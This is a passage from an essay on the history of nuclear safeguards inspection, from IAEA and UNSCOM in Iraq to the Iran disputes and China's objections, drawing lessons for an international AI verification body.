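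The old system worked as its designers intended. Rosenthal and colleagues know of no significant diversion of declared material under an NPT agreement. The Agency checked that a state's declaration was correct, meaning that everything on the list was still there, but paid little attention to whether the list was complete. An AI developer could likewise hand over accurate test results for every model on its list but leave its strongest model off the list.

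Some governments knew more about Iraq's nuclear program than the IAEA did. In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, they were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases for its centrifuges, and at least one suspected a site called Tarmiya, but none gave the IAEA evidence it could use. Sharing what they knew might not have helped, because the purchases did not show where the centrifuges were, and the IAEA would have needed a special inspection to enter an undeclared site. Special inspections required strong evidence, and governments had come to regard them as accusations.

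After the war, governments did share what they knew with the inspectors. Their tips led the first inspection team to suspicious buildings at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, the second to hidden enrichment equipment, and the sixth to the weapons programme's documents. The Washington Institute quotes Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General from 1981 to 1997, as concluding in 1992 that no meaningful inspection was possible without information about where a state might be hiding things.

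### Satellite images in the boardroom

The inspectors in Iraq had powers given to them by a victorious coalition, but in North Korea they worked under an ordinary safeguards agreement, which took effect in April 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation. IAEA inspectors took plutonium samples and wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where North Korean staff had handled the material. Laboratories can analyse single particles from such swipes, a technique that only intelligence services had used before the inspections in Iraq. Plutonium changes in composition at a known rate after separation, and the differing ages of the samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in several operations rather than the one it had declared.

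The IAEA wrote in 1993 that mistakes in declarations are common and that closer investigation usually resolves them, but that it had not resolved some major inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration. The United States then supplied satellite images of two structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made. North Korea called the structures military sites and refused to let inspectors in.

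Blix formally requested a special inspection in February 1993. When his staff showed the American images to the Board of Governors, Rosenthal and colleagues report, the Board was "stunned to silence". Although the Agency had until recently been averse to any outside information, the Board accepted the images and demanded access. When North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT, the Board reported the case to the Security Council. The Agency's own samples already contradicted North Korea's declaration, so the governors did not have to rely on Washington's word alone.

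The Council could not make North Korea comply. The United States negotiated directly with North Korea to freeze its nuclear plants, and the IAEA supervised the freeze.

### The Additional Protocol

The Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997, after a committee had negotiated it for about nine months. A state that adopts it gives the Agency five kinds of information, each of which closes a gap that Iraq had used: its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is present, its factories for certain specialised equipment, its exports of that equipment, and its plans for the next ten years.

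The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places. The US nuclear security agency, NNSA (2020), lists the grounds for a visit. Inspectors may go to any declared nuclear site, mine or waste store to make sure nothing undeclared is there, and they may confirm that a closed plant is closed. They may also go elsewhere to resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's reports. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that this can include locations the state never declared.

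The Agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum is two hours for another building on a site where inspectors are already carrying out a routine inspection or checking a building's design, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). Under this rule, inspectors counting fuel at Tuwaitha could have entered the building next door as little as two hours after asking. The Agency does not have to accuse anyone to request such a visit, because these visits are a normal part of the system.

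Negotiators left some reporting requirements out of the Additional Protocol to get agreement. States report exports of specialised equipment but not imports, and the equipment lists omit both equipment for making the weapon itself and "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Adoption is voluntary in practice, and as late as March 2009 six non-nuclear-weapon states with more than one nuclear facility, including Iran, Egypt and Brazil, had not adopted the Protocol.

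The five nuclear-weapon states each chose which provisions of the Additional Protocol to accept. Germany and Japan cared a good deal about what the five accepted, and Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the Protocol would have failed if the five had offered nothing. The United States accepted every provision, except where inspections would touch on national security. China and Russia accepted only provisions connected with activities in states without nuclear weapons, and their offers did not include complementary access. The Protocol is therefore a poor precedent for sending inspectors into Chinese AI laboratories.

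### What UNSCOM received from intelligence agencies

The IAEA dealt only with Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1991 the Security Council set up a separate body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to deal with chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors, and it had no intelligence section.

UNSCOM asked governments for help. According to TIME, the US Air Force lent it a U-2 spy plane and crew and provided detailed photographs from spy satellites. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997, counted at least 40 other contributing countries. France, Britain and Russia all sent intelligence and weapons experts to serve on inspection teams, and one of the Russians was a senior KGB officer.

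Some of UNSCOM's arrangements looked bad even before anyone suspected spying. Blix told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that its teams, sometimes close to 100 people, flew in through Bahrain, where they received briefings at an American base and returned for debriefing after the inspection. Iraqi officials could work out without a secret source that the Americans heard the inspectors' findings first. The IAEA did not use the base.

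### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM knew about

Until 1995, Iraq denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. That year Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq's special security units moved and hid weapons material. UNSCOM's leaders decided to listen to the units' radios. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence service to provide scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks.

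The operation had the code name Shake the Tree. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that during 1996 and 1997 couriers took the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. TIME's sources said the British grew tired of the work because 99% of the conversations were useless. Butler and his colleagues worried about what would happen if Iraqi guards searched a backpack.

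The Americans offered an automatic listening system. In March 1998, officers of the US Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid listening devices in everyday objects. The devices sent their recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), where computers searched them for key words. The system was safer for the inspectors, but UNSCOM now depended on the NSA for anything it learned from the recordings.

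The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to overthrow. American officials conceded to TIME that the recordings could help in tracking his guards and choosing bombing targets, though they called the information only moderately useful. Even an honest arrangement between UNSCOM and Washington could hardly have prevented such use, because once the NSA had a recording, nobody at the UN could control which parts American planners used.

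### The antennas that UNSCOM did not know about

A second operation ran at the same time. Gellman (1999) described it in the *Washington Post* on 2 March, citing documents and US government employees who spoke anonymously. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi factories and laboratories. At first the cameras recorded onto tapes, which inspectors drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations.

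American technicians built and maintained the relays. UNSCOM did not know that the technicians worked for US intelligence or that they had put hidden antennas in some of the stations. The antennas picked up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These signals travel in a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop, so they are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. The technicians placed some relays close to important points in the Iraqi network.

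The messages were about ordinary military business, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in when an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops. Springer pointed out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the two operations differed in the respects that matter most for judging them. UNSCOM's leaders had approved Shake the Tree as a way of finding forbidden weapons, while the antennas served American military planning and UNSCOM got nothing from them.

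Washington chose not to tell Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, or Butler after him. Gellman's sources said the CIA did tell the two men's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. One official said the United States did not want to depend on a multinational body for access, because that body might change how it worked. Officials had considered that discovery could discredit international inspection, but they thought discovery unlikely and the conflict with Iraq important enough to justify the risk.

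There was a real chance that the American eavesdropping would be discovered. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic when U-2 planes passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted signals and reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be running an interception operation from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted the Iranian message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

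Gellman's account relies on unnamed sources, and Ekeus did not believe it. He argued that the relays stood outdoors under Iraqi control, and that Iraqi counterintelligence dismantled them all the time and would have found anything unusual. But Gellman also had documents, and the US government's replies did little to refute him.

### What Washington admitted, and how UNSCOM ended

The first reports of spying appeared on 6 January 1999. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that day's official statements. The US administration acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their search for weapons. It denied working with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". This left open whether information that UNSCOM collected for another purpose had proved useful for undermining the regime. Within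 days, US officials confirmed the interception that UNSCOM knew about.

US officials continued to deny anything more. At a briefing on 7 January, a senior official said that the United States had not put its own agents on UN teams. On 23 February, a State Department spokesman said that talk of espionage inside UNSCOM served only Saddam Hussein's propaganda. When Gellman asked about the antennas a week later, spokesmen for the White House, the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department declined to repeat a categorical denial. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that the White House still insisted that everything the United States did had supported UNSCOM. In Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999), a Pentagon spokesman says, when asked, that he does not draw a line between spying and gathering information.

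Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, was in an awkward position because UNSCOM answered to the Security Council rather than to him. The *Washington Post* reported in January that Annan had convincing evidence of spying, but his spokesman said he had none. Some American officials suspected Annan's staff of leaking the story to get rid of Butler, whom Russia and China also wanted gone. After the March report, Annan said he had no direct knowledge of the operation but would have preferred everyone working under the UN's name to concentrate on disarmament. Butler reportedly told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". All three men worried that the affair would damage future arms control.

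By then UNSCOM had already left Iraq. It withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let it return. China, France and Russia favoured replacing it with a less confrontational body. The scandal made it much harder to send the same organisation back, though it had not driven the inspectors out. Blix called the scandal one reason for the Security Council's decision to start again. In the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Ekeus instead blames the British government and its foreign secretary, Robin Cook, for forcing UNSCOM's dissolution despite American doubts.

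In December 1999, the Council's Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Four members abstained.

### Blix's one-way street

Blix came out of retirement to run UNMOVIC and brought with him the IAEA's rule that it could receive intelligence but would give none in return. He explained to Scoblic and Rice in June 2000 how this would work (*Anticipating Inspections*). A single officer would receive all intelligence and assess it critically, because almost as much of the information in circulation was false as true. Only that officer and Blix would see everything. If UNMOVIC wanted to use a tip in an inspection, the government that had supplied it would decide whether this endangered its source. Inspectors would work under UN contracts, and Blix promised to dismiss anyone found to have a second employer.

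He also moved the transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. He later told an audience in California that Iraq understandably feared inspectors would report its conventional weapons to foreign governments, which could then bomb them. IAEA Bulletin (2004) printed an account of the talk.

Some information also went from the inspectors to the intelligence agencies. Blix accepted that UNMOVIC would have to tell the agencies what it was interested in, and a good analyst can learn something from such requests. Ten years later he told the Iraq Inquiry that his staff had probably let suppliers know whether a tip had led to anything. Suppliers need at least that much to improve their tips, but each confirmed tip also verifies the location of something for a foreign military, so an inspected state has reason to object even to this limited feedback.

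The new staff rules would not have stopped the hidden antennas either. Blix said that the IAEA would never have tolerated inspectors with two jobs "if we had known it", and Ekeus and Butler could say the same. UNSCOM's larger weakness was letting one interested government build and service its equipment when UNSCOM had no one able to check it. An AI intermediary that tested Chinese models on American hardware, or American models with Chinese software, would take the same risk.

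### The forged Niger documents

UNMOVIC and the IAEA got into Iraq only in November 2002. Blix thought Iraq admitted them mainly because American troops were gathering nearby. The events of 1991 still affected their work. Nobody wanted to be fooled again, and Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons that year without inviting inspectors to watch. Inspectors had tried to account for the weapons much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, by subtracting what Iraq had used and destroyed from what it had once owned. The figures did not match. Blix at first found the gaps suspicious because he believed Iraqis were meticulous bookkeepers, but he later concluded that their records from the end of the Gulf War were simply poor.

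UN inspectors carried out about 700 inspections, and Blix recalled only three cases in which they found anything at sites suggested by intelligence agencies: some nuclear documents, some missile parts and several empty chemical warheads.

The best-known tip was false. The United States and Britain had said that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and in February 2003 Washington gave it documents that appeared to record a sale by Niger. The Agency obtained genuine letters from Niger's government and, VOA reported, checked the documents' format, contents and signatures against them. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Warrick (2003), in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*, adds that outside experts had also examined them.

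The CIA's declassified paper *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) shows that four days later the agency did not dispute the finding. It also records that a foreign government had supplied the documents and that the Americans had expressed doubts about them when passing them on, so the IAEA had not caught Washington in a deliberate forgery. The IAEA had tested a powerful member's evidence against an independent source and announced an unwelcome result within weeks, as a useful intermediary must be able to do, but the invasion still began on 20 March.

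### American fears of leaks, and a law about them

Governments that supply intelligence also worry about leaks. If inspectors go straight to the right site, the inspected state will ask how they knew. It may change its codes, move its equipment or arrest someone.

In October 1996, about seven months after UNSCOM's relays began transmitting, Congress restricted the intelligence the United States could give the UN. The restriction is now section 112 of the National Security Act. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the government may give no intelligence to the UN, any organisation "affiliated with" it or their staff unless the President certifies to four congressional committees that the Director of National Intelligence has set up procedures to protect American sources and methods, and has worked with the UN to make sure they are followed. The President can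 waive this condition by certifying in writing that sharing is in the interest of national security, but cannot delegate either decision.

The law therefore sets a condition on sharing but does not ban it. Congress added it through section 308 of Public Law 104-293, originally as section 110 of the Act, and renumbered it in 1997. An older version, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on intelligence sharing with United Nations* (2015), also required the President to report regularly on what the UN had received and to tell Congress within 15 days of learning of a leak. The regular reports did not have to cover intelligence that went only to Americans with security clearances working at the UN. Congress dropped these reporting duties in 2010. The section does not define "affiliated", so its effect on a new AI body would depend partly on how closely that body was tied to the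 UN.

### Does better protection bring more sharing?

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call the supplier's problem a disclosure dilemma, which they describe in a draft chapter of their book *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state that knows of a violation gains from exposing it, because others may then help to stop the violator. But the state incurs an "adaptation cost" if the violator, or anyone else, learns how the state found out and changes behaviour. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but kept quiet.

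An international organisation can ease the dilemma by receiving a state's evidence and keeping it secret. In an invented example, exposing a violation brings a state a benefit of 30, and losing the source does it a harm of 100. Publishing the evidence then leaves the state 70 worse off. If it can get the same benefit by telling an inspectorate that has a 10% chance of leaking, the expected harm falls to 10 and the state is 20 better off on average.

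In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the idea with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection of intelligence at the Agency led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

It is hard to show that the IAEA's better handling of intelligence led to fewer secret nuclear plants, because much else changed in the 1990s. The Agency began using swipe samples and satellite images, and it gained the Additional Protocol. South Africa gave up its bombs and joined the NPT, and Argentina and Brazil moved towards inspecting each other. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of secret plants. The Agency also improved its protection for all intelligence suppliers at once, and no comparable agency kept the old system, so there is nothing to compare the results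 with.

Governments may also have shared more because the Agency had become more likely to act on what they gave it. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that governments kept their evidence about Iraq to themselves before 1991 partly because the Agency could not have acted on it. Once the Board had shown in the North Korean case that it would act, a tip was more useful, even if the risk of a leak had stayed the same. A lower risk of leaks and a greater chance of action would both have encouraged sharing, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

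The number of suspected facilities can fall because states stop building secret plants or because they hide them better. But more intelligence should at first turn up more suspected plants, so a decline is somewhat stronger evidence of fewer secret plants than it looks. If the vault works, outsiders will never hear of some disclosures, so sharing may have risen more than the measurements show. Blix's experience supports the argument about sharing. He found that suppliers needed an assurance that their information would not "float around freely", and that his restrictions worked. It is much less certain that better protection leads to fewer secret plants.

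Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that inspectors cannot do without this help, because intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. Carnegie and Carson do not dispute the need, but they warn that it gives the suppliers quiet influence, because they decide which violations to reveal. The United States, for example, said nothing about Pakistan in 1978 but showed its pictures of North Korea in 1993. Even if every picture is genuine, the inspectors' attention may follow one country's interests, which is part of why Iran would later quarrel with the IAEA over information from third parties. Blix's rule does not prevent this, because it controls only the information that inspectors pass on to others.

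## 2003–2026: How Iran, Russia and China came to question the IAEA

### Judging a whole country

The Additional Protocol let IAEA inspectors into more places, but the agency still had to decide which ones to visit. Under the old rules, this depended on the type of plant. Two similar reactors got about the same number of inspections whether they were in Canada or Iran, so countries with large nuclear industries took up most of the inspectors' time even when nobody suspected them of anything. The State-Level Concept, which grew out of the reforms after Iraq, starts with the country as a whole.

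IAEA staff first work out the routes a country could take to get material for a bomb, such as taking fuel from a declared reactor or enriching uranium in a secret plant. They estimate how quickly the country could complete each step with its existing industry and skills, and choose the inspections most likely to catch a step in time. A country that has never built a centrifuge may get fewer visits to its uranium store than one that has. The staff base these judgements partly on outside information, such as satellite images, trade data and intelligence from other governments.

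The agency was slow to explain the new system to its members. Hibbs's *Intel Inside* (2012) describes how the agency's technical specialists kept coining new labels for the system while many governments lost track of what the labels meant. When members asked for an explanation, the IAEA produced *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). They still had questions, so the Director General issued *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014), which places the concept within the agency's existing legal powers.

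One of the labels was "information-driven safeguards", which Russian diplomats began calling "intelligence-driven" instead. Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, attributes this to a fear that the agency would act on bad information and so give the United States cover to interfere with Russia's allies. Moscow also resented two recent events. It disliked how the agency had handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran, and American intelligence had surprised it in 2009 by revealing a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran borrowed the Russian phrase, and its ambassador told the Board in 2012 that Western countries wanted intelligence-driven safeguards so that they could enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

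In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (Berdennikov, 2014), Russia also objected that the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, would now decide how often and how intensively to inspect each state, partly using information from third parties. A government could check how the old rules were applied because they were the same for every plant of a given type, but it can't easily check a judgement based on intelligence it hasn't seen.

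This complaint has some merit, even if Russia made it for selfish reasons. In *IAEA Safeguards*, the American and Russian experts Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues accept that the concept has made it harder for the Secretariat to manage information, reach decisions and evaluate its own effectiveness. But the old method had missed several secret plants in Iraq, and nobody has suggested a way to find such plants without outside information. In 2026 Russia's mission to the UN still said the new approach was "merely an experiment" until the Board had received a full report and made a decision.

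### A leaked graph and a leaked cable

In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph, said to come from Iran, with calculations of the energy released by a nuclear explosion. Officials of a country that wanted to strengthen the case for stopping Iran's programme had given it the graph. Two American physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, soon pointed out a large error that they thought professional weapons scientists were unlikely to make. Hibbs considered the graph too obscure to prove anything either way. After talking to people who might know, he believed that the IAEA had already seen it and had argued internally about whether it was genuine.

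Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who was Director General from 2009 to 2019, would neither confirm nor deny this. The agency was in a harder position than with the forged Niger documents, which it could compare with genuine letters from Niger's government. Governments also blur or trim their evidence before handing it over, to hide how they got it, which makes it harder to authenticate. Nothing suggests the IAEA leaked the graph. But a supplier that finds the agency too cautious can publish the evidence itself, and the public will then associate the agency with a document it never endorsed.

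Amano was already under suspicion because of a US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks released in 2010. The cable dated from October 2009, a few weeks before he took office. According to the cable, Amano had told the American ambassador that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, but that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's alleged weapons work.

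The cable is an American diplomat's summary of a private conversation, and Amano, newly elected, had reason to flatter the agency's largest contributor. It contains nothing about altering a finding. Amano's later record is mixed. In November 2011 he published a report, based partly on member states' intelligence, suggesting that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Washington welcomed the report and Moscow attacked it. After 2016 he repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments under the nuclear deal, while President Trump was preparing to abandon the deal. Still, an Iranian official who had read the cable could reasonably wonder whether Amano had made Washington other promises.

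### Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran's dispute with the agency began after an exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors visited the next year and found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for almost two decades. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions when Iran would not stop enriching uranium. China and Russia voted for those sanctions.

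In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit enrichment and accept unusually close inspection in exchange for an end to sanctions. Instruments measured enrichment continuously. Inspectors tracked the main parts of centrifuges and followed uranium from the mine onwards, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol.

The deal also had a procedure for disputes over undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. A decision needed only five votes, so the United States, the three European countries and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran accepted this, presumably because it badly wanted the sanctions lifted. It got some protection in return, since it generally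 had to admit inspectors only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans.

In December 2015 the Board closed its investigation of Iran's past weapons work. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the agency's access to its centrifuge workshops.

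A second investigation was under way by then. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had stolen an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and it shared the contents with the IAEA. Amano responded that the agency took no information at face value. Inspectors then took swipe samples at places Iran had never declared, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction. The best reply to the charge that intelligence drives the results is that a hostile state supplied the lead but the agency found the uranium itself. However, no foreign service was giving the agency Israel's archives, and this reply does not answer Mahmoud Nabavian, an Iranian member of parliament, who asked in 2025 why the agency should listen to Israel when it has not joined the NPT itself.

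In May 2025 the agency reported its findings on four undeclared locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* judged that the report contained clear evidence of safeguards violations but no evidence of a current secret weapons programme. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in non-compliance, with Russia and China voting against. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material".

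### Two wars

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants the next morning, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that the agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. It also records that Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, and that Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had succeeded Amano, replied that no circumstances allowed a state to suspend its safeguards agreement.

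In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at every declared plant, including the bombed ones. Iran took no steps to carry them out. On 20 November the Board demanded that Iran account for its uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026 to advise on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heaviest fighting died down in April, and an interim agreement in June broke down within weeks.

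On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), China and Russia had joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". The association expected no action from the Council because both countries can veto it. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reported that when Grossi briefed the Council in October, the two voted against putting the subject on the agenda. They also deny that the UN sanctions on Iran, which the Europeans moved to restore in 2025, are in force. In a joint statement, China, Iran and Russia call Grossi's reports on those sanctions resolutions "politically driven".

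### What reached Iran's enemies

Iranian officials have made several accusations against the agency, and the strength of the evidence varies widely. The gravest is that Grossi or his inspectors secretly gave information to Israel and the United States. In June 2025 an Iranian outlet published documents, supposedly stolen from Israel, as proof. According to Israel Hayom's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, they included a request for a meeting with Grossi from when he chaired a group of nuclear exporting countries, and an email about a university panel. An Israeli newspaper is not a neutral source on this, but neither document would prove espionage even if genuine. A month later Nabavian said that Iran had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes, which Okaz's *إيران* reported without supporting evidence. In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic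 energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, called Grossi an "obedient agent" of Iran's enemies, again without publishing proof. No evidence comparable to the documents about American antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations has come to light.

Grossi told reporters in October 2025 that he "vigorously" rejected the charge of helping the attackers (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred from US-bombed*). He also said that nobody could believe an IAEA report would set off a military operation.

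Iran has a stronger case when it complains about the agency's official reports. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. The United States sits on the Board, so it routinely receives this information, and Israel can read much of it in the press. When the agency circulated a confidential report on 13 November 2026, Reuters and Bloomberg both had it the same day. Grossi has also spoken publicly about where he thinks the most highly enriched uranium is. Iran protested in March 2026 that such disclosures broke the secrecy rule in its safeguards agreement. That rule has an exception for the Board, but one of the Board's members, the United States, was bombing Iran's nuclear plants.

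How much the attackers gained from the IAEA's information is unclear. American intelligence had found Fordow before the IAEA did. In February 2026 the agency noticed vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it saw them in commercial satellite images, which Washington could also buy. Years of daily inspections may still have revealed details of layout and routine that satellites can't capture. Outsiders can't tell whether any of those details leaked.

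Iran also argues that the agency's findings gave its enemies a pretext, and the timing is consistent with this. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that the 2025 attack came a day after the Board's finding, and the 2026 war a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. But Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered preparations for the first attack in November 2024, months before the Board voted. Within a week of that attack, Grossi also weakened the case for war by saying on CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry answered, "This is too late," according to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*. He argued that Grossi had obscured this in the report on which the Board had relied. A careful reader could have found the point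 in the report, but the Board's resolution was about compliance, and news headlines focused on the resolution.

The fear of spying became more concrete in November 2026, when the US State Department offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear sites, equipment and scientists. Iran objected that this would tempt inspectors to gather intelligence for Washington. The maximum reward is more than an inspector could earn in a century. Grossi wrote to Iran that his staff would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. He could hardly promise more, since the agency depends on the honesty of several hundred people and cannot control what a member state offers them.

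### What inspectors can see now

Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian plants almost every day. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but since the second war began it has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power station. For the rest, the agency relies on satellite images and what it learned earlier.

The IAEA last had a full account of Iran's enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when it put the stock enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg. Weapons use uranium enriched to roughly 90%, which is close to that level. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, based on the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of the stock. It does not know how much survived the bombing or where the remainder is, and it has lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium.

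The IAEA has never inspected the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025. Inspectors cancelled their first visit when the war began, and a year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. By November it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, defended the refusal before the September vote in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He relies on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can excuse a state when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He points out that the agency withdrew its own inspectors because staying was too dangerous. He also argues that a finding of non-compliance needs credible evidence, and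 that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

The argument about danger is persuasive for a bombed tunnel that the American president is threatening to bomb again, but less so for the plants that the 2025 strikes left undamaged. Iran reported several attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, yet inspectors worked there in June with Iran's cooperation. Najafi's assurance that Iran has not suspended its obligations is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. The standard agreement lets the Board act when the agency cannot rule out diversion, and Iran accepted those terms in 1974.

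By the end of November Iran had added a political condition. Eslami said the agency could not demand access to the attacked plants until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage draws a lesson for AI from the first war. He observes that hardly anyone disputed the agency's main findings, yet the bombing went ahead. In his view, the parties disagreed over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors are bad at establishing. An AI inspectorate could likewise count a country's largest data centres but miss a decision to switch off a safety feature. Brundage's account explains why accurate reports did not prevent the war, but Iran complains that they made it worse, which is the greater worry for a state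 deciding whether to open its AI laboratories.

### China, the submarines and the sea water

China mostly supported Iran from the side. Its own disputes with the agency concern two American allies, Australia and Japan.

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The standard safeguards agreement allows a state to take nuclear material out of safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as powering a ship, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia would be the first state to use this clause, and inspectors could not freely visit a submarine at sea.

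Beijing argued that the clause was never meant to cover the transfer of weapons-grade material from a nuclear-weapon state. It wanted a committee open to all members to settle the matter and objected to the Secretariat negotiating with the three countries alone. This resembles Russia's objection to the State-Level Concept, since in both cases a power that cannot count on the Secretariat wants the member states to decide. James Acton, the analyst who defends inspectors' use of intelligence, also worried about the precedent, warning in 2021 that other countries could use the same clause to hide material for a bomb. Australia answered that it would receive the fuel sealed inside complete reactors and would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel.

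In September 2022 Grossi reported that he was satisfied with how the three AUKUS countries had dealt with the agency so far. China called the report one-sided. Later that month it proposed a critical resolution at the General Conference but withdrew it for lack of support. China did repeatedly get the subject onto the Board's agenda.

The other dispute is more useful for judging an AI intermediary, because China eventually took part in the checking. Japan planned to release treated radioactive water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant into the Pacific and asked the IAEA to review the plan. In July 2023 the agency concluded that the release met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. China rejected the report, even though a Chinese expert had sat on the agency's task force. It said that the report did not fully reflect the experts'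 views and that the agency had relied on samples collected by Japan. When the release began on 24 August, China banned all Japanese seafood.

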